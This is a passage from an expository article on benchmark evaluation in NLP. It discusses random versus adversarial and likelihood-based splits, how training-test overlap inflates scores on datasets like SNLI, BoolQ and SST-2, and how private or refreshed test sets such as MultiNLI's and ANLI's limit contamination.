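Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independent test sets or, failing that, several hard splits. The evidence is stronger for new test sets than for hard splits. Over all seven tasks, the average squared error in predicting the result on new text was 0.030 for random splits and 0.011 for adversarial ones. But nearly all of that improvement comes from the two tasks on identifying and swapping words. On the other five, the averages calculated from the published scores are about 0.005 for random splits and 0.004 for adversarial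 ones. An adversarial split makes the test data hard, but that data may or may not differ from the training data in the same ways as new text.

The gap in results between random splits and new text reflects differences in vocabulary and subject as well as overlap, because the new text came from other books, another news agency or a later period.

*We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (2021) discusses overfitting and the use of development sets. Larson and Shah (2026) found that the hardest splitting method varied between datasets, and they recommend using more than one method.

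A researcher can draw many random splits by assigning whole documents, rather than individual sentences, to the training or test set. The researcher can then measure how much the ranking of systems varies between splits without putting text from the same source in both sets. Testing how a system handles text written later still requires collecting such text.

### Is a lower score just a harder test?

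As in the word-pair experiments, a stricter split often changes the difficulty of the test items and the size of the training set as well as the overlap. A drop in the score therefore cannot be attributed entirely to the reduced overlap.

SNLI provides a clear example. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely each hypothesis was, given its premise and label. They put the least likely hypotheses in the evaluation set, then tried the reverse. The accuracies are in percent, and ELECTRA is a pretrained language model:

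| | Random split | Unlikely hypotheses held out | Likely hypotheses held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, large version | 91.0 | 82.6 | 96.7 |
| People | 88.7 | 83.6 | – |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 70.2 | 64.6 | – |

ELECTRA lost 8.4 points on the unlikely hypotheses, but people, who had no training set to overlap with, also lost 5.1, so much of the drop must come from harder or less clearly labelled items. The reversed split also separates likely from unlikely hypotheses, yet ELECTRA scored almost 6 points higher on it than on a random split. The effect was smaller on the reading benchmark BoolQ, where ELECTRA scored 85.5 percent on random splits, 82.6 on unlikely questions and 85.8 on likely ones.

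A split that puts the most unusual items in the test set can leave more overlap than SNLI's original split. It ranks each premise-hypothesis pair separately, so the same premise can appear in training with an ordinary hypothesis and in the test set with an unusual one. The model's score falls even though it may have trained on many of the test premises.

Accuracy can hold steady even when training and test data are easy to tell apart. Larson and Shah split the film-review sentences of SST-2 so that a classifier could tell training sentences from test sentences almost perfectly, yet sentiment accuracy did not fall. The two parts differed mainly in length, with averages of 7 and 15 words, and the sentiment model did about equally well on short and long sentences. On a dataset of questions classified by type, the same method lowered accuracy by 36 points.

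The score on a split does not show how much overlap the split has, so it is better to measure overlap directly.

To find out how much of a drop is removed inflation, researchers can keep the test items fixed and change only the training data. For an NLI dataset with three hypotheses per premise, the experiment could go like this:

1. Hold out 3,000 premises with all their items. Use one item per premise as the test set and set the other 6,000 aside.
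2. Train a model on the remaining data and test it.
3. Replace 6,000 random training items with the ones set aside, train again, and test on the same 3,000 items.

Suppose a model scores 85 percent on an ordinary random split, 78 percent on the group split in step 2 and 82 percent in step 3. Shared premises then account for 4 of the 7 points between the random and group splits. The other 3 come from differences in the test items or training size, or from chance.

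### Private and refreshed test sets

A careful split protects a test score only while the test items stay out of training data. Williams and colleagues released MultiNLI's test sentences without labels and had the competition site Kaggle score the predictions. Hidden labels prevent a model from memorising the answers, but the sentences are public. A developer could label them with a strong model and train on the result. About nine in ten of the labels would be right if that model were as accurate as RoBERTa.

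New test items avoid overlap with training data, at least until someone publishes them. ANLI has a new test set for each of its three rounds, with premises new to the dataset. But in the first two rounds, only the hypotheses and labels were created for ANLI, and the premises are Wikipedia passages that a language model has probably seen.

A refreshed test set can also differ in difficulty from the one it replaces. After training on all three rounds of ANLI, RoBERTa scored 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4 percent on the test sets for rounds 1, 2 and 3. The writers had to fool stronger models in each round, so the decline is not evidence that the first score was inflated. A lower score on a new test set suggests inflation only if models that never trained on the old items score equally well on both sets.
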